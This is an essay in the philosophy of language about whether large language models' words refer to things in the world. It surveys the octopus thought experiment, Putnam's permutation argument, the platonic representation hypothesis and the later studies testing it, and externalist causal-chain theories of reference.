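In their story, A and B are English speakers stranded on separate islands who telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on the islands, but it is good at statistics and in time learns to predict how B will answer. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. Its small talk is convincing, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went, the octopus can't build one because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", and A accepts this because B often said it about A's projects. Later a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't give a useful answer.

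Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. To learn meaning is to learn which expressions go with which intents, and intents are about things outside language.
2. Text on its own supplies the expressions without the intents or the things.
3. Nobody can learn a relation by observing only one side of it.
4. So a system that learns from text alone cannot learn meaning.

Two smaller cases support the third premise. Bender and Koller imagine a model that has read all the Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub but has never seen what any program does when it runs. Someone then asks it to run one. They also imagine a model trained on a large amount of English text and a separate collection of unlabelled photographs. A user then asks it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are absurdly unfair, and say that this is the point, because the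 training data lacks what the model would need to do the tasks.

The conclusion, however, is about understanding in their sense. Working out what A wants takes more than having a state about coconuts, so the octopus might have such a state and still be unable to help with the catapult. A conclusion about reference requires the parallel claim that text also leaves out conventional meaning, including what "coconut" stands for.

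Besides drawing this conclusion, Bender and Koller predict that the octopus's answers will eventually go wrong. They tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a 2019 model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Better advice from a later model would count against the prediction but wouldn't by itself refute the conclusion, since they hold that A can make sense of a reply even when the octopus means nothing by it.

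Bender and Koller's argument doesn't cover systems that also learn from examples in which people have labelled how pieces of text are related, so it applies only partly to today's post-trained chatbots. They also accept an objection about Java. Shared code contains unit tests, short checks that state what output a program should give for a certain input, and a learner equipped to interpret these could begin to learn what programs do. This concession weakens their argument less than it might seem to, because a program's inputs and outputs can be text and so, unlike a coconut, can themselves appear in the training data.

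### Two routes from a question to a claim

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, put the contrast between people and models into mathematical form. They use category theory, which describes a subject by means of objects and the arrows between them. Their objects are sets and their arrows are relations, so one starting point can lead to several results. Suppose someone wants to know the capital of France. There are two routes to an answer:

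- **By reading:** H → C → Pred(W)
- **By asking a model:** H → C′ → G × C′ → O → Pred(W)

H is the person's situation, including their question and what they already know. On the first route, the person reads and interprets C, the things people have written. On the second, they type a prompt, which software turns into tokens (C′). A trained model from the set G turns these tokens into an output in O, perhaps the string "Paris", which the person interprets. Both routes end in Pred(W), the set of propositions about the possible worlds W. A proposition here is a set of worlds, so "Paris is the capital of France" is the set of all worlds in which that is true.

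Neither route starts from the world. The world comes in through a separate arrow, x: H → W, which stands for human experience. The model has no such arrow, and the user carries out the last step of the model's route, from string to proposition.

Floridi and colleagues count the model's answer as sound when P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), which means that every proposition a reader gets from the model is one that a well-informed person could have got from reliable texts. If the question is what photosynthesis needs, "light and carbon dioxide" is sound, though it omits water. "Light, carbon dioxide and soil" is not sound, and they call such failures hallucinations. An answer can meet this condition whether or not the model refers to anything, because the condition compares the model's answers only with human ones. The claim about grounding therefore needs an argument of its own:

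1. To solve the grounding problem, a system must connect symbols to things for itself, through perception, through reliable causal channels or by taking part in the human practice of giving and asking for reasons.
2. Language models only process material that people have already connected to the world.
3. So language models do not solve the problem, however good their answers are.

They say that models "circumvent" the problem because a model inherits the connections between words and things without possessing them. The people who wrote its training text had already made those connections, so the model can produce sentences that come out true when people read them without connecting any words to things itself.

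The diagram illustrates the second premise but can't prove it, because Floridi and colleagues chose not to draw an arrow from the model to the world and assigned the interpretation of its output to the user. The human route as drawn doesn't go through experience either. A person who has never been to France and looks up its capital goes from H to C to Pred(W). Floridi and colleagues could fairly answer that this reader has seen other cities and belongs to a community whose members have seen Paris. But then the difference between reader and model lies in what the reader brings to the text, which the diagram shows as a single unexplained arrow.

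Floridi and colleagues' treatment of cameras is also questionable. They count a digital image as another human-made representation, so they conclude that robots and models trained on pictures also only circumvent the symbol grounding problem. This is plausible for a captioned photograph in a training set, but much less so for a robot's view of the cup in front of it, because nobody composed that view and it changes when the cup moves. They reply that a robot processes representations and lacks experience of the world, but they would need to defend the requirement of experience separately.

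Even if all the premises are true, the argument may support derivative reference better than mere quasi-intentionality. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that some of a model's internal states track features of the world. Floridi and colleagues answer that any such tracking is parasitic on the grounding in the training text and that any resulting reference is derivative, but derivative reference is still reference. Elsewhere they make the stronger claim that a model has no grounding at all, which doesn't follow from its having borrowed some.

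### Does text carry information about the world?

These arguments differ on whether text carries any information about the world beyond its own form. Bender and Koller come closest to saying that it carries none when they write that, to a system with no other access to meaning, the form of English sentences includes no information about what speakers refer to. Searle says that the information in the room exists only in the eyes of the programmers and interpreters, but his argument does not need this claim. Floridi and colleagues hold that text does carry some information about the world.

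In the ordinary statistical sense of information, the premise is false. One thing carries information about another if learning about the first changes the probability of the second:

P(world is so | text is so) ≠ P(world is so)

Text carries this kind of information about the things people write about. If coconuts sank in water, A and B would no longer send messages about coconuts drifting ashore, and the octopus tapping their cable would find different patterns in the messages. The patterns depend on coconuts because A and B live among them. Floridi and colleagues accept the general point that people write about a world they share, so words for causally related things tend to occur together, and patterns in text mirror some of the world's structure.

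Bender and Koller observe that the distribution of words may not match the distribution of things, and give the example of four-legged dogs. Presumably people rarely write that a dog has four legs, but do mention it when a dog has three. Text still carries some information about the world despite this mismatch. Bender and Koller's wording elsewhere allows for this. They say that text lacks a *sufficient* signal for learning meaning, and that models learn "some reflection of meaning".

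That weaker premise is much harder to refute. The octopus may learn that coconuts float, grow on trees and can be thrown, but it has learned "float", "tree" and "throw" in the same way as "coconut", so Harnad's dictionary problem applies to those words too. Bender and Koller add that the octopus couldn't pick out the coconut from a set of objects in front of it. It may still be able to refer to coconuts, just as many people who couldn't pick out a quince in a fruit bowl can refer to quinces when they ask whether a shop has any.

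Even a lot of information about coconuts would not amount to reference to them. Suppose the octopus has an internal state that becomes active whenever A writes about coconuts. The state carries information about coconuts, but also about A's thoughts, the words she types and the electrical pulses in the cable. One day she mistakes a gourd for a coconut and reports finding a coconut on the beach. The state becomes active, and the octopus answers exactly as B would have. The state is in error if it represents what is on the beach, but accurate if it represents A's thoughts or the pulses. The correlations are the same on each interpretation, so we can't use them to determine which is correct.

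Floridi and colleagues choose the interpretation closest to the text, writing that a model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France but doesn't learn that it is. Words are the nearer cause of what the model learns, but that doesn't settle whether its states refer to the world. When A looks at a real coconut, her visual states depend more directly on the patterns of light on her retinas than on the coconut, yet she sees the coconut. Something other than causal nearness must make her visual state about the coconut, and showing that a text-only model cannot refer would require showing that the model lacks it.

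## Can relations among a model's representations fix what they refer to?

Correlation alone doesn't settle whether the octopus's coconut state is about coconuts or about the islanders' thoughts or words. The state's relations to the octopus's other states might settle it. The octopus presumably also has states for floating, trees and throwing, and perhaps only coconuts are related to floating, trees and throwing in the way the coconut state is related to those other states.

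Language models make the idea attractive because their vectors carry information through their relations to one another. If a developer trains the same network twice from different random starting points, Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, point out, the vector for "cat" will point in a different direction each time, but its relations to the other vectors will be much the same. The last step of a language model's computation shows why the direction doesn't matter. The model scores each candidate token v by taking the inner product of its current vector h with a stored vector e_v for that token. Roughly, the score is higher the more closely the two vectors point the same way. If we apply the same rotation Q to all these vectors, every score stays the same:

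⟨Qh, Qe_v⟩ = ⟨h, e_v⟩

So the numbers in a vector can't by themselves make it about cats. Its relations to other vectors or something outside the model might do that.

### Meaning as conceptual role

According to conceptual-role semantics, a word or concept gets its meaning from its conceptual role, the pattern of inferences and associations that links it to others. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill borrow an example from the philosopher Ned Block. The equation f = m·a relates force, mass and acceleration without exactly defining any of them. Most people who use it can't say what a force ultimately is, but their thoughts about forces still have meaning.

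Everyday words can work similarly. A country could make its postage stamps out of glass, make them larger than a house or track them entirely online, so no physical feature of familiar stamps seems essential. Very roughly, something is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards became a way to pay, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

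If this is right, whether a model means anything by "stamp" depends on how its internal states relate to each other. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that nobody can settle the question from the model's architecture or training data alone. They also think a model can learn conceptual roles from text, because people's conceptual roles produced the text. In the same way, one can work out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements, because gravity produced them.

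Their position on reference is harder to pin down. They call it "just one (optional) aspect" of a word's conceptual role, relevant to some concepts and not to others. This works for "justice" or "perpetual motion machine", but less well for "coconut". A thought that coconuts float is accurate only if coconuts float, so a state with that content has to be about coconuts. For ordinary words, their account therefore depends largely on their further claim that having the appropriate relationships "allows you to determine the reference".

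How plausible it is that conceptual role fixes reference depends on what the role includes. Philosophers call a role "long-armed" if it includes what prompts a person to apply a word and what they then do, and "short-armed" if it includes only what happens inside the head. Seeing a coconut and reaching for it could well help fix what "coconut" refers to, but a text-only model does neither. Piantadosi and Hill define conceptual role by the relations between internal states, which makes it short-armed, so those relations alone would have to determine reference.

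Their best case is probably logic. They write that a symbol AND stands for "and" only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the appropriate way, so that, for example, TRUE AND FALSE gives FALSE. But suppose we read TRUE as *false*, FALSE as *true* and AND as *or*. The example then becomes "false or true gives true", which is correct, as are the other three combinations. The truth table therefore doesn't settle whether AND stands for "and" or "or". Other facts could settle it, for instance that the system asserts the sentences it marks TRUE, but these go beyond the relations among the three symbols.

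### Three cities, rearranged

Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that this kind of reinterpretation is available for any language that describes more than one thing. Take a small language with three names and the predicate "is a capital". An interpretation, I, assigns a city to each name and a set of cities to the predicate. Now take a permutation p, a rule that sends each city to exactly one city so that none is left out. Let p send Paris to Rome, Rome to Milan and Milan to Paris, and use it to define a new interpretation, I′:

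I′(name) = p(I(name))

I′(predicate) = p[I(predicate)]

Here p[S] is the set we get by applying p to every member of S.

| Expression | What I assigns | What I′ assigns |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Paris | Rome |
| "Rome" | Rome | Milan |
| "Milan" | Milan | Paris |
| "is a capital" | {Paris, Rome} | {Rome, Milan} |

On the ordinary interpretation, "Paris is a capital" is true because Paris is in the set {Paris, Rome}. On the new one, it is true because "Paris" refers to Rome, which is in the set {Rome, Milan}. "Milan is a capital" is still false on the new interpretation, because "Milan" refers to Paris, which isn't in {Rome, Milan}.

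Every sentence of the language keeps its truth value under this reinterpretation. Because p never sends two cities to the same city, a city belongs to a set S exactly when p(city) belongs to p[S]. The same holds for relations such as "is north of" if we apply p to both members of each pair. "Not" and "and" depend only on the truth values of the sentences they combine, and "some" and "every" still range over the same three cities. So "There are exactly two capitals" stays true, even though every name now refers to a different city.

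Adding sentences doesn't fix what the words refer to. If the language also mentions the Seine, we add the river to the domain, extend p to it and reinterpret "lies on" to match. Putnam gave a stronger version in which the sentences keep their truth values in every possible world. He showed that "A cat is on a mat" could keep its truth conditions even if "cat" sometimes referred to cherries and "mat" to trees.

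Switching from I to I′ changes nothing inside a language model, including its vectors, its inferences and the probabilities it gives to the next token. However well the model predicts true sentences, its success fits both interpretations equally. The argument also applies to everything people say and think, so it doesn't show that models fail to refer. It shows that if people refer to Paris when they say "Paris", something besides the truth of their sentences and the relations among them must make it so.

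### Any three spoons will do

Putnam's rearrangement reassigns the names among the same cities. The mathematician Max Newman had noticed in 1928 that the names could even be assigned to things other than cities. He was replying to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we can know only the structure of the physical world.

If "Paris", "Rome" and "Milan" each named one of three spoons, and "is a capital" applied to the first two, every sentence of this small language would keep its usual truth value. We can reinterpret relations in the same way, because in logic a relation is just a set of ordered pairs, and any such set exists if its members do. A model's vectors may form an intricate pattern of near and far, but any collection of the right size has *some* relation with the same pattern. Claiming only that such a relation exists among things in the world therefore amounts to claiming that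 the world contains enough things.

The obvious reply, which David Lewis defended in the 1980s, is that a set of spoon pairs made up for the purpose shouldn't count. He held that some properties and relations are more natural than others because they mark real similarities, and that an interpretation is better, other things being equal, if it assigns the more natural ones to our words. Being a capital is a reasonably natural property, unlike being the city to which p sends a capital.

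Putnam anticipated this proposal. He argued that adding "Words refer to natural properties" to our theory only adds another sentence, and we can reinterpret "natural" and "refer" along with everything else. Lewis objected that this misunderstands the proposal, which requires the properties to *be* natural, not just that a sentence saying so be true. Lewis seems right. If a law allows only adults to vote, the fact that someone could reinterpret the word "adult" doesn't make a child eligible.

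But if this reply is right, relations among representations aren't enough, because the pattern in the vectors doesn't determine which of the world's relations are natural. Requiring the relation to be causally relevant leads to the same problem. Distances between cities affect what people write, and so affect the weights of a model trained on their writing, whereas the arrangement of three spoons on a table doesn't. This requirement excludes the spoons, but only by appealing to the history of the text.

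Shared structure and causal relevance still leave several candidates for what a model's states represent. Distances between cities, travellers' beliefs about those distances and the patterns in travel writing all have roughly the same structure, and all are causally relevant to the model. Geographical distance may be the most natural candidate, but it is hard to see why that alone would make it what the states represent. Some philosophers try to settle the question by appealing to selection history, that is, to what training selected the states to track.

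### Colours, directions and maps

Newman's objection that a structural match is trivial applies only when we can choose the relation afterwards. Several experiments fixed the relation in advance, and their results were not trivial.

In the early study *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared a model's vectors for colour words with human colour perception. They used the colour chips that English speakers describe with each word to place it in CIELAB, a colour space whose distances approximate how different two colours look to people. They then tested whether words for similar-looking colours had similar vectors, and whether a linear function could map one space onto the other. Both tests showed a significant correspondence, which was closer for warm colours than for cool ones. They didn't expect a perfect match, because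 people use colour words for much more than reporting what they see.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues later reproduced the result in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) and added a comparison with pictures. They derived a colour layout solely from how often colours occur together in small photographs. This layout resembled both the one from text and the perceptual one.

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick asked whether a few examples are enough to connect such a structure to a new domain. They gave language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, a few small text grids, each labelled with a direction such as "left", then tested them on directions missing from the examples. They ran a similar test with colour words and numerical colour codes. The smaller models did poorly, but the largest could label several unseen cases. Piantadosi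 and Hill take this to suggest that language models already have the right relations before they are given the examples.

That may well be so, but the examples are still doing some work. Suppose a model knows of the four compass directions only which are opposite and which are next to each other. There are eight ways of matching the words to the real directions that respect this, namely four rotations and their mirror images. Showing the model which way is north reduces these to two, because east and west could still be the wrong way round. Showing it east as well leaves only one. The structure greatly reduces the number of examples needed, but not to zero. (In Patel and Pavlick's experiment the grid was itself a piece of text, so even a perfect score would have connected words to other symbols.)

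More anchors help in larger systems too. Ramidi and Scharp describe a simulation by Aho and colleagues of how children learn words. The simulated learner started with some words already matched to images, and had to match two new words to two new images by comparing their relations to the matched ones. It was right about 80% of the time with about 21 matched words and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing.

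A fixed relation can connect much of a model's representation of space to real locations. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and trained probes, simple functions that read information from a model's activations, to recover latitude and longitude. For places across the world, a linear probe on the largest model accounted for about 91% of the variation in these coordinates. Other probes recovered dates, such as the years historical figures died. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a country out of a probe's training, its predictions for that country got worse. They suggested that the probes partly memorise how to convert the model's coordinates into latitude and longitude.

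Something outside the model has to supply the conversion, since a map and its mirror image contain the same distances. But any reshuffling of a large set of real cities changes at least some of the distances between them. So if a certain relation among the vectors stands for distance on the ground, the structure does determine which vector goes with which city, and Putnam's rearrangement fails. Putnam would reply that what "distance" refers to can be rearranged as well. The experiments can't rule that out, because Gurnee and Tegmark, not the model, chose geographical distance as the relation to test.

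### Do text and images lead to the same structure?

Huh and colleagues make the most ambitious structural claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis, in which they propose that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". In Plato's allegory, prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of things. Huh and colleagues compare images and text to two sets of shadows cast by the same world.

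They support the idea with an argument about an idealised world made up of separate events. Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

Suppose every event has exactly one picture and one description, and each of these belongs to only one event. Two descriptions then occur together as often as the corresponding pictures do, so the table of pointwise mutual information values is the same for text and images. Certain training methods produce vectors whose inner products match this table up to a constant. A text model and an image model trained perfectly in this way would therefore have the same relations among their representations. Huh and colleagues accept that the real world isn't like this, and ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

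Even in the idealised world, the table would contain only frequencies. A different set of events that occurred together with the same frequencies would produce the same table, so Newman's objection applies here too.

To test for convergence with real data, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions. They computed an alignment score as follows:

1. Give each image to a vision model and each caption to a language model, and keep the resulting vectors.
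2. For each pair i, find the k images closest to its image, N_img(i), and the k captions closest to its caption, N_text(i).
3. Calculate the proportion of neighbours that the two lists share: sᵢ = |N_img(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k.
4. Average sᵢ over all the pairs.

For example, with k = 2, suppose the two images nearest to a photograph of a cat show a lynx and a dog, and the two captions nearest to its caption describe a dog and a mouse. The lists share only the dog, so this pair scores 1/2. Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours, for which unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. More capable language models aligned better with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between this and a perfect score of 1 was noise or a real difference.

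Several groups have since re-examined this evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some other measures of alignment rise with model size even for unrelated models. Longer vectors produce more similarity by chance. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, repeated the whole calculation each time, and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled data usually gave. The trend then largely disappeared for measures that compare overall geometry. For one of these, the correlation between alignment and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. The group concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on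 the distances between them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even this agreement is very detailed. Among only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be another car simply because nothing closer is available. They therefore enlarged the collection to 15 million image-text pairs. When they compared each item's ten nearest neighbours, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. The score for text and images stayed stable if the number of neighbours grew along with the collection. So the two kinds of model form similar broad categories but seem to arrange the members of a category differently.

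*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that this collapse is at least partly an effect of scale, because the ten nearest neighbours among millions of items are much closer to the original item than the ten nearest among a thousand. Koepke and colleagues would agree that they were testing finer distinctions. But models of the same kind scored much higher, which suggests that scale isn't the whole explanation.

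Researchers also disagree about whether better language models still align better with vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levelled off for recent models when they measured ability by reasoning tests, though it partly continued on older language benchmarks. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues report that the trend persists for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. They too find that text and vision models align much less closely with each other than with models of their own kind.

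The coarseness matters more to reference than the trend does. If the structures share only the fact that dogs are near other dogs and cars near other cars, they will match about as well after we swap a spaniel for a terrier. Coarse agreement could therefore at most help determine that a state is about some dog or other.

Computing any of these scores also requires knowing which caption belongs to which image. A more direct test of the structural view withholds this information. Ramidi and Scharp report that Schnaus and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 with ten classes of object, which allow 3,628,800 possible matchings between words and images. The best fit between the two structures got up to 100% of the matches right. A larger-scale method classified 51.1% of images correctly without any paired examples, compared with 10% for guessing. Koepke and colleagues warn that such results come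 from restricted datasets and don't extend to realistic ones. Still, the results show that it is sometimes possible to match two structures without knowing any of the pairs in advance.

That result is impressive, but the counterpart was a set of vectors in a vision model, which are themselves representations. This matters because the two models may track different similarities, which is how Koepke and colleagues explain the mismatch. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model may find the nearest match in a car at the same angle, while the language model finds it in a caption about the same make. Both similarities are real, and neither is a gerrymandered relation of the kind Newman described, so Lewis's preference for natural relations doesn't obviously settle which one the shared structure is supposed to capture.

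*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more general criticism that alignment scores can't solve the disjunction problem, the problem of what distinguishes a correct cause of a state from a mistaken one. The scores measure how representations vary together, so two models that both confuse fog with smoke could align perfectly.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that text, images and other data share a common structure, but they warn against inferring too much from it. The words for "dragon" in English and Portuguese have very similar relations to the words for "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons fit the same pattern, though dragons don't exist. One could answer that the structure does fix the reference here, since nothing in the world fits it. But to give that answer, we must first decide which things and relations the structure has to fit.

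### Structure as the medium of borrowed reference

The physicist Joo Yull Rhee gives structure a smaller role in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. He agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that relations between words can't by themselves connect any word to the world. He calls relational structure "the medium" through which a model could acquire a derivative form of reference from human language.

Rhee suggests that a speaker refers through a "referential profile", a set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, uses and corrections that can converge on something. He thinks philosophers too often picture reference as a line from one word to one thing. A person's profile for Paris might include a childhood trip, the Louvre and the knowledge that it isn't the capital of Germany. Two people can have quite different profiles and still talk about the same city, because each can correct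 the other. A model has no memory of visiting Paris, but it may inherit the parts of such profiles that leave traces in text. Rhee describes a causal path from the world to human practice, then to language, training data, the model's weights and finally its output.

He also explains how training could store the profiles. Let z_v be the model's score for token v, p(v | h) the probability it gives that token, and L its prediction error. Then

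∂L/∂z_v = p(v | h) − 1 if v is the actual next token, and p(v | h) otherwise.

Training reduces L by making the actual token more probable and lowering every other token's score in proportion to the probability the model gave it. After "Paris is the capital of", the text continues with "France", so training favours "France". After "Paris, Texas, is", it favours different words. Rhee argues that over many such examples the weights come to separate the profile of the French capital from that of the town in Texas, and that the surrounding words determine which one becomes active. He finds further support in experiments where changing a model's activations produces a corresponding change in its output.

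This is a plausible account of how a chatbot could distinguish Tom's Paris from the other one. It also avoids Putnam's argument, because Rhee doesn't expect the pattern to fix the reference. The pattern preserves distinctions that people have already made, and their dealings with the two places are supposed to supply the connection to the world. But Rhee doesn't explain why a profile should converge on the city rather than on people's beliefs or words about it, and his equations would be the same in either case.

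## Do a model's words inherit reference from the people who wrote its training text?

If the pattern inside a model can't determine what its words refer to, the history of those words might. Models learn to produce the name "Paris" from text by people who were already using it for a city, and perhaps the name in a model's output refers to that city because it comes from them. This idea is similar to externalism, a view philosophers proposed about people decades before anyone applied it to chatbots. Externalism holds that what a word refers to depends partly on causes and history outside the speaker's head.

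### Chains, twins and an ant

The externalists argued against description theories, on which a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. Saul Kripke pointed out in his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*, that speakers often have no such description, or a wrong one. A man who knows only that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist can't tell him apart from Murray Gell-Mann, but he still refers to Feynman when he uses the name. Someone who thinks Einstein invented the atomic bomb has a false belief about Einstein.

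Kripke instead explained a name's reference by the chain of speakers who passed it on. Feynman's parents named their baby and talked about him to friends, who talked about him to other people. A speaker at the far end of this chain refers to Feynman because the chain leads back to him, even if the speaker has forgotten where they heard the name. Kripke added that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If someone hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark, their use of it for the pet doesn't refer to the emperor.

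Putnam made a similar case about words for kinds of thing. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ, which looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. Before modern chemistry, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and people on both believed the same things about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids each community had used it for. Speakers also rely on living experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but someone who points at an elm and calls it a beech still says something false, because her word refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

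In *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam described an ant that crawls across sand and happens to leave a line resembling a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and doesn't intend to draw him. Putnam concluded that the line doesn't depict Churchill, however good the likeness, and that if the ant had traced Churchill's name instead, the name wouldn't refer to him either.

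Putnam also discussed a machine that converses well in writing but has no senses. He thought its talk of apples no more refers to apples than the ant's line depicts Churchill. He granted that the machine has some causal connection to apples through its programmers, who have seen them, but he thought this connection too weak, partly because the machine would go on talking in the same way if all the apples in the world vanished. But that is true of much human talk too. A person who has only read about dodos would talk about them in the same way whether or not they had died out. So later externalists could disagree with Putnam about machines and still accept what he said about the ant.

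### One sentence about Peano

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* gives the example of Luke, a logic student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. It credits Peano with proving in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, which Kurt Gödel actually proved. Luke then repeats the claim in a text to a friend. His only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, but his message is still a false statement about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be a statement about anyone.

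Now suppose that a language model trains on the sentence Luke read and prints that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that its word may refer to Peano too goes roughly like this:

1. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because of the word's history in his community, and not because of anything Luke has experienced, believes about Peano or can do.
2. The words in a model's training text have the same kind of history.
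3. So a model's lack of experience, beliefs and abilities doesn't by itself prevent its "Peano" from referring.
4. If the model uses "Peano" in a way that continues the community's history with the name, then its "Peano" refers to Peano.

The first three steps only remove an objection, and the fourth depends on a condition that is far from settled. Mandelkern and Linzen consider whether continuing the history takes an intention. If it does, the intention required would be a light, implicit one to use the word as the community does, which Luke has and ants lack. It can't be an intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, since Luke's beliefs fit Gödel. Nor can it be a conscious thought about how one's community uses the name, because small children use names successfully without one. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have the implicit intention, though Hattiangadi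 and Schoubye deny that models can defer to a community in this way.

Mandelkern and Linzen think there is some initial evidence in favour of models, because they talk in ordinary ways and so look closer to Luke than to the ants. This is weaker evidence than it would be with a stranger on a train, since developers train models to imitate ordinary talk. Their other example is Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. Most people would accept that Izzy refers to Peano when he writes the name, which is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't rule out reference. But Izzy also writes "Get me out of here!", and we assume that he means it because he has a human brain. The example doesn't show whether something without a human brain has the light intention.

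### Is the history of a word enough?

Ostertag's *Language Models and Externalism* attacks the first step by asking why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. The word's history can explain why it refers to H₂O and not to Twin Earth's XYZ, because our use of the word has involved H₂O and never XYZ. But every sample of water that anyone ever named or drank also contained oxygen, so the same history connects the word to both H₂O and oxygen and can't explain why it refers to only one of them.

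Ostertag questions whether it helps to add that we defer to chemists, who never call pure oxygen "water". Chemists ask for a glass of water like everybody else, and even at work they mean different things by the word. A chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept nearly anything that is mostly H₂O, but one who is studying isotopes won't. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to exactly the right expert uses, and it is hard to see how they could do that without some of the beliefs and abilities that the first step sets aside.

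Ostertag seems right that history alone doesn't explain how "water" came to refer to water. But that problem concerns how people fix a word's reference, and models mostly take over words whose reference people have already fixed. A child who has never heard of oxygen can borrow the reference of "water", whatever made the word refer to the liquid rather than to one of its ingredients. So the oxygen problem gives no special reason to doubt that a model could borrow it too.

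Ostertag's other objection is more serious. In Kripke's account, an intention connects each speaker to the one before. Without it, something else must explain why a later use of a name continues the chain instead of merely resembling earlier uses. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models had such intentions, or if reference turned out not to need them, but he doubts that either condition holds. This leaves him closer to Mandelkern and Linzen than the tone of the exchange suggests, because they had left the question of intention open.

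In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy first object to the argument's scope. Chains of use work for names and words like "water", but it is unclear what "democracy" would lead back to, and "here" refers to a different place whenever the speaker moves. They ask what location a language model has for its "here" to refer to. This seems a good reason to limit the conclusion to names and words for kinds, which still make up a large part of the vocabulary.

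They also reject externalism itself. On their internalist view, words are instructions to the mind's systems for thinking and planning, and people, rather than words, refer to things. Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader exactly the same marks, and the difference lies in the reader, who suspects that somebody meant something by the message. But if the wind had blown the marks into the sand, a reader who took them for a message would be mistaken about where the marks came from.

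Baggio and Murphy imagine a model trained only on accidental ant trails that spelled English sentences becoming as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia. They treat it as fairly obvious that this would have no philosophical significance. But an externalist can treat the two models as a Twin Earth pair, because they might be identical inside even though only one learned from people who were talking about Peano. It is at least natural to say that only the Wikipedia model's "Peano" has anything to do with the man.

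In the end, Baggio and Murphy want to keep something close to reference. They point out that if a model's biography of Peano referred to nobody, we could call parts of it true and other parts false only by relying on how readers interpret it. They suggest that a model's text about electrons is *about* electrons, as it would be if a person had written it, even though neither the model nor its words can refer to them. In the terms used here, this is close to derived intentionality, because the text is about electrons as a result of how people use the word "electron".

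### Training in place of an intention

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch tries to explain how a model's words could refer without the intention Kripke requires, which is to use a name for the same thing as the person one learned it from. He assumes that models have no mental states and asks only whether their words refer, not whether a model itself refers to anything by producing them. Kripke's condition could apply when a speaker first picks up a name or each time she uses it afterwards. For later uses, Koch thinks it is enough that she never decides to use the name for something else, since people don't form a new intention every time they say "Obama". A model without intentions automatically meets this weaker condition.

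To pick up a name, a speaker must also continue the use she heard, and for people an intention ensures this. Kripke introduced the intention to exclude people like the aardvark's owner, who reuse a name for something else. Koch argues that developers exclude such cases by training a model to use words in "just the same way" as its training text does, so the reference carries over without any intention on the model's part. He extends the argument to words such as "water", "tiger" and "money", which people can introduce by pointing to samples and then pass on like names. Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, also approaches the question from Kripke's criticism of description theories, together with Keith Donnellan's.

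Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects to Koch's treatment of both stages. Green thinks that speakers do need an intention each time they use a name, but that it can be as implicit as the intentions that guide us when we walk or eat. If a woman who had mentioned Barack Obama several times told us that she hadn't intended to refer to anybody, we would begin to doubt that she had been talking about the former president, even though she never decided to use the name differently.

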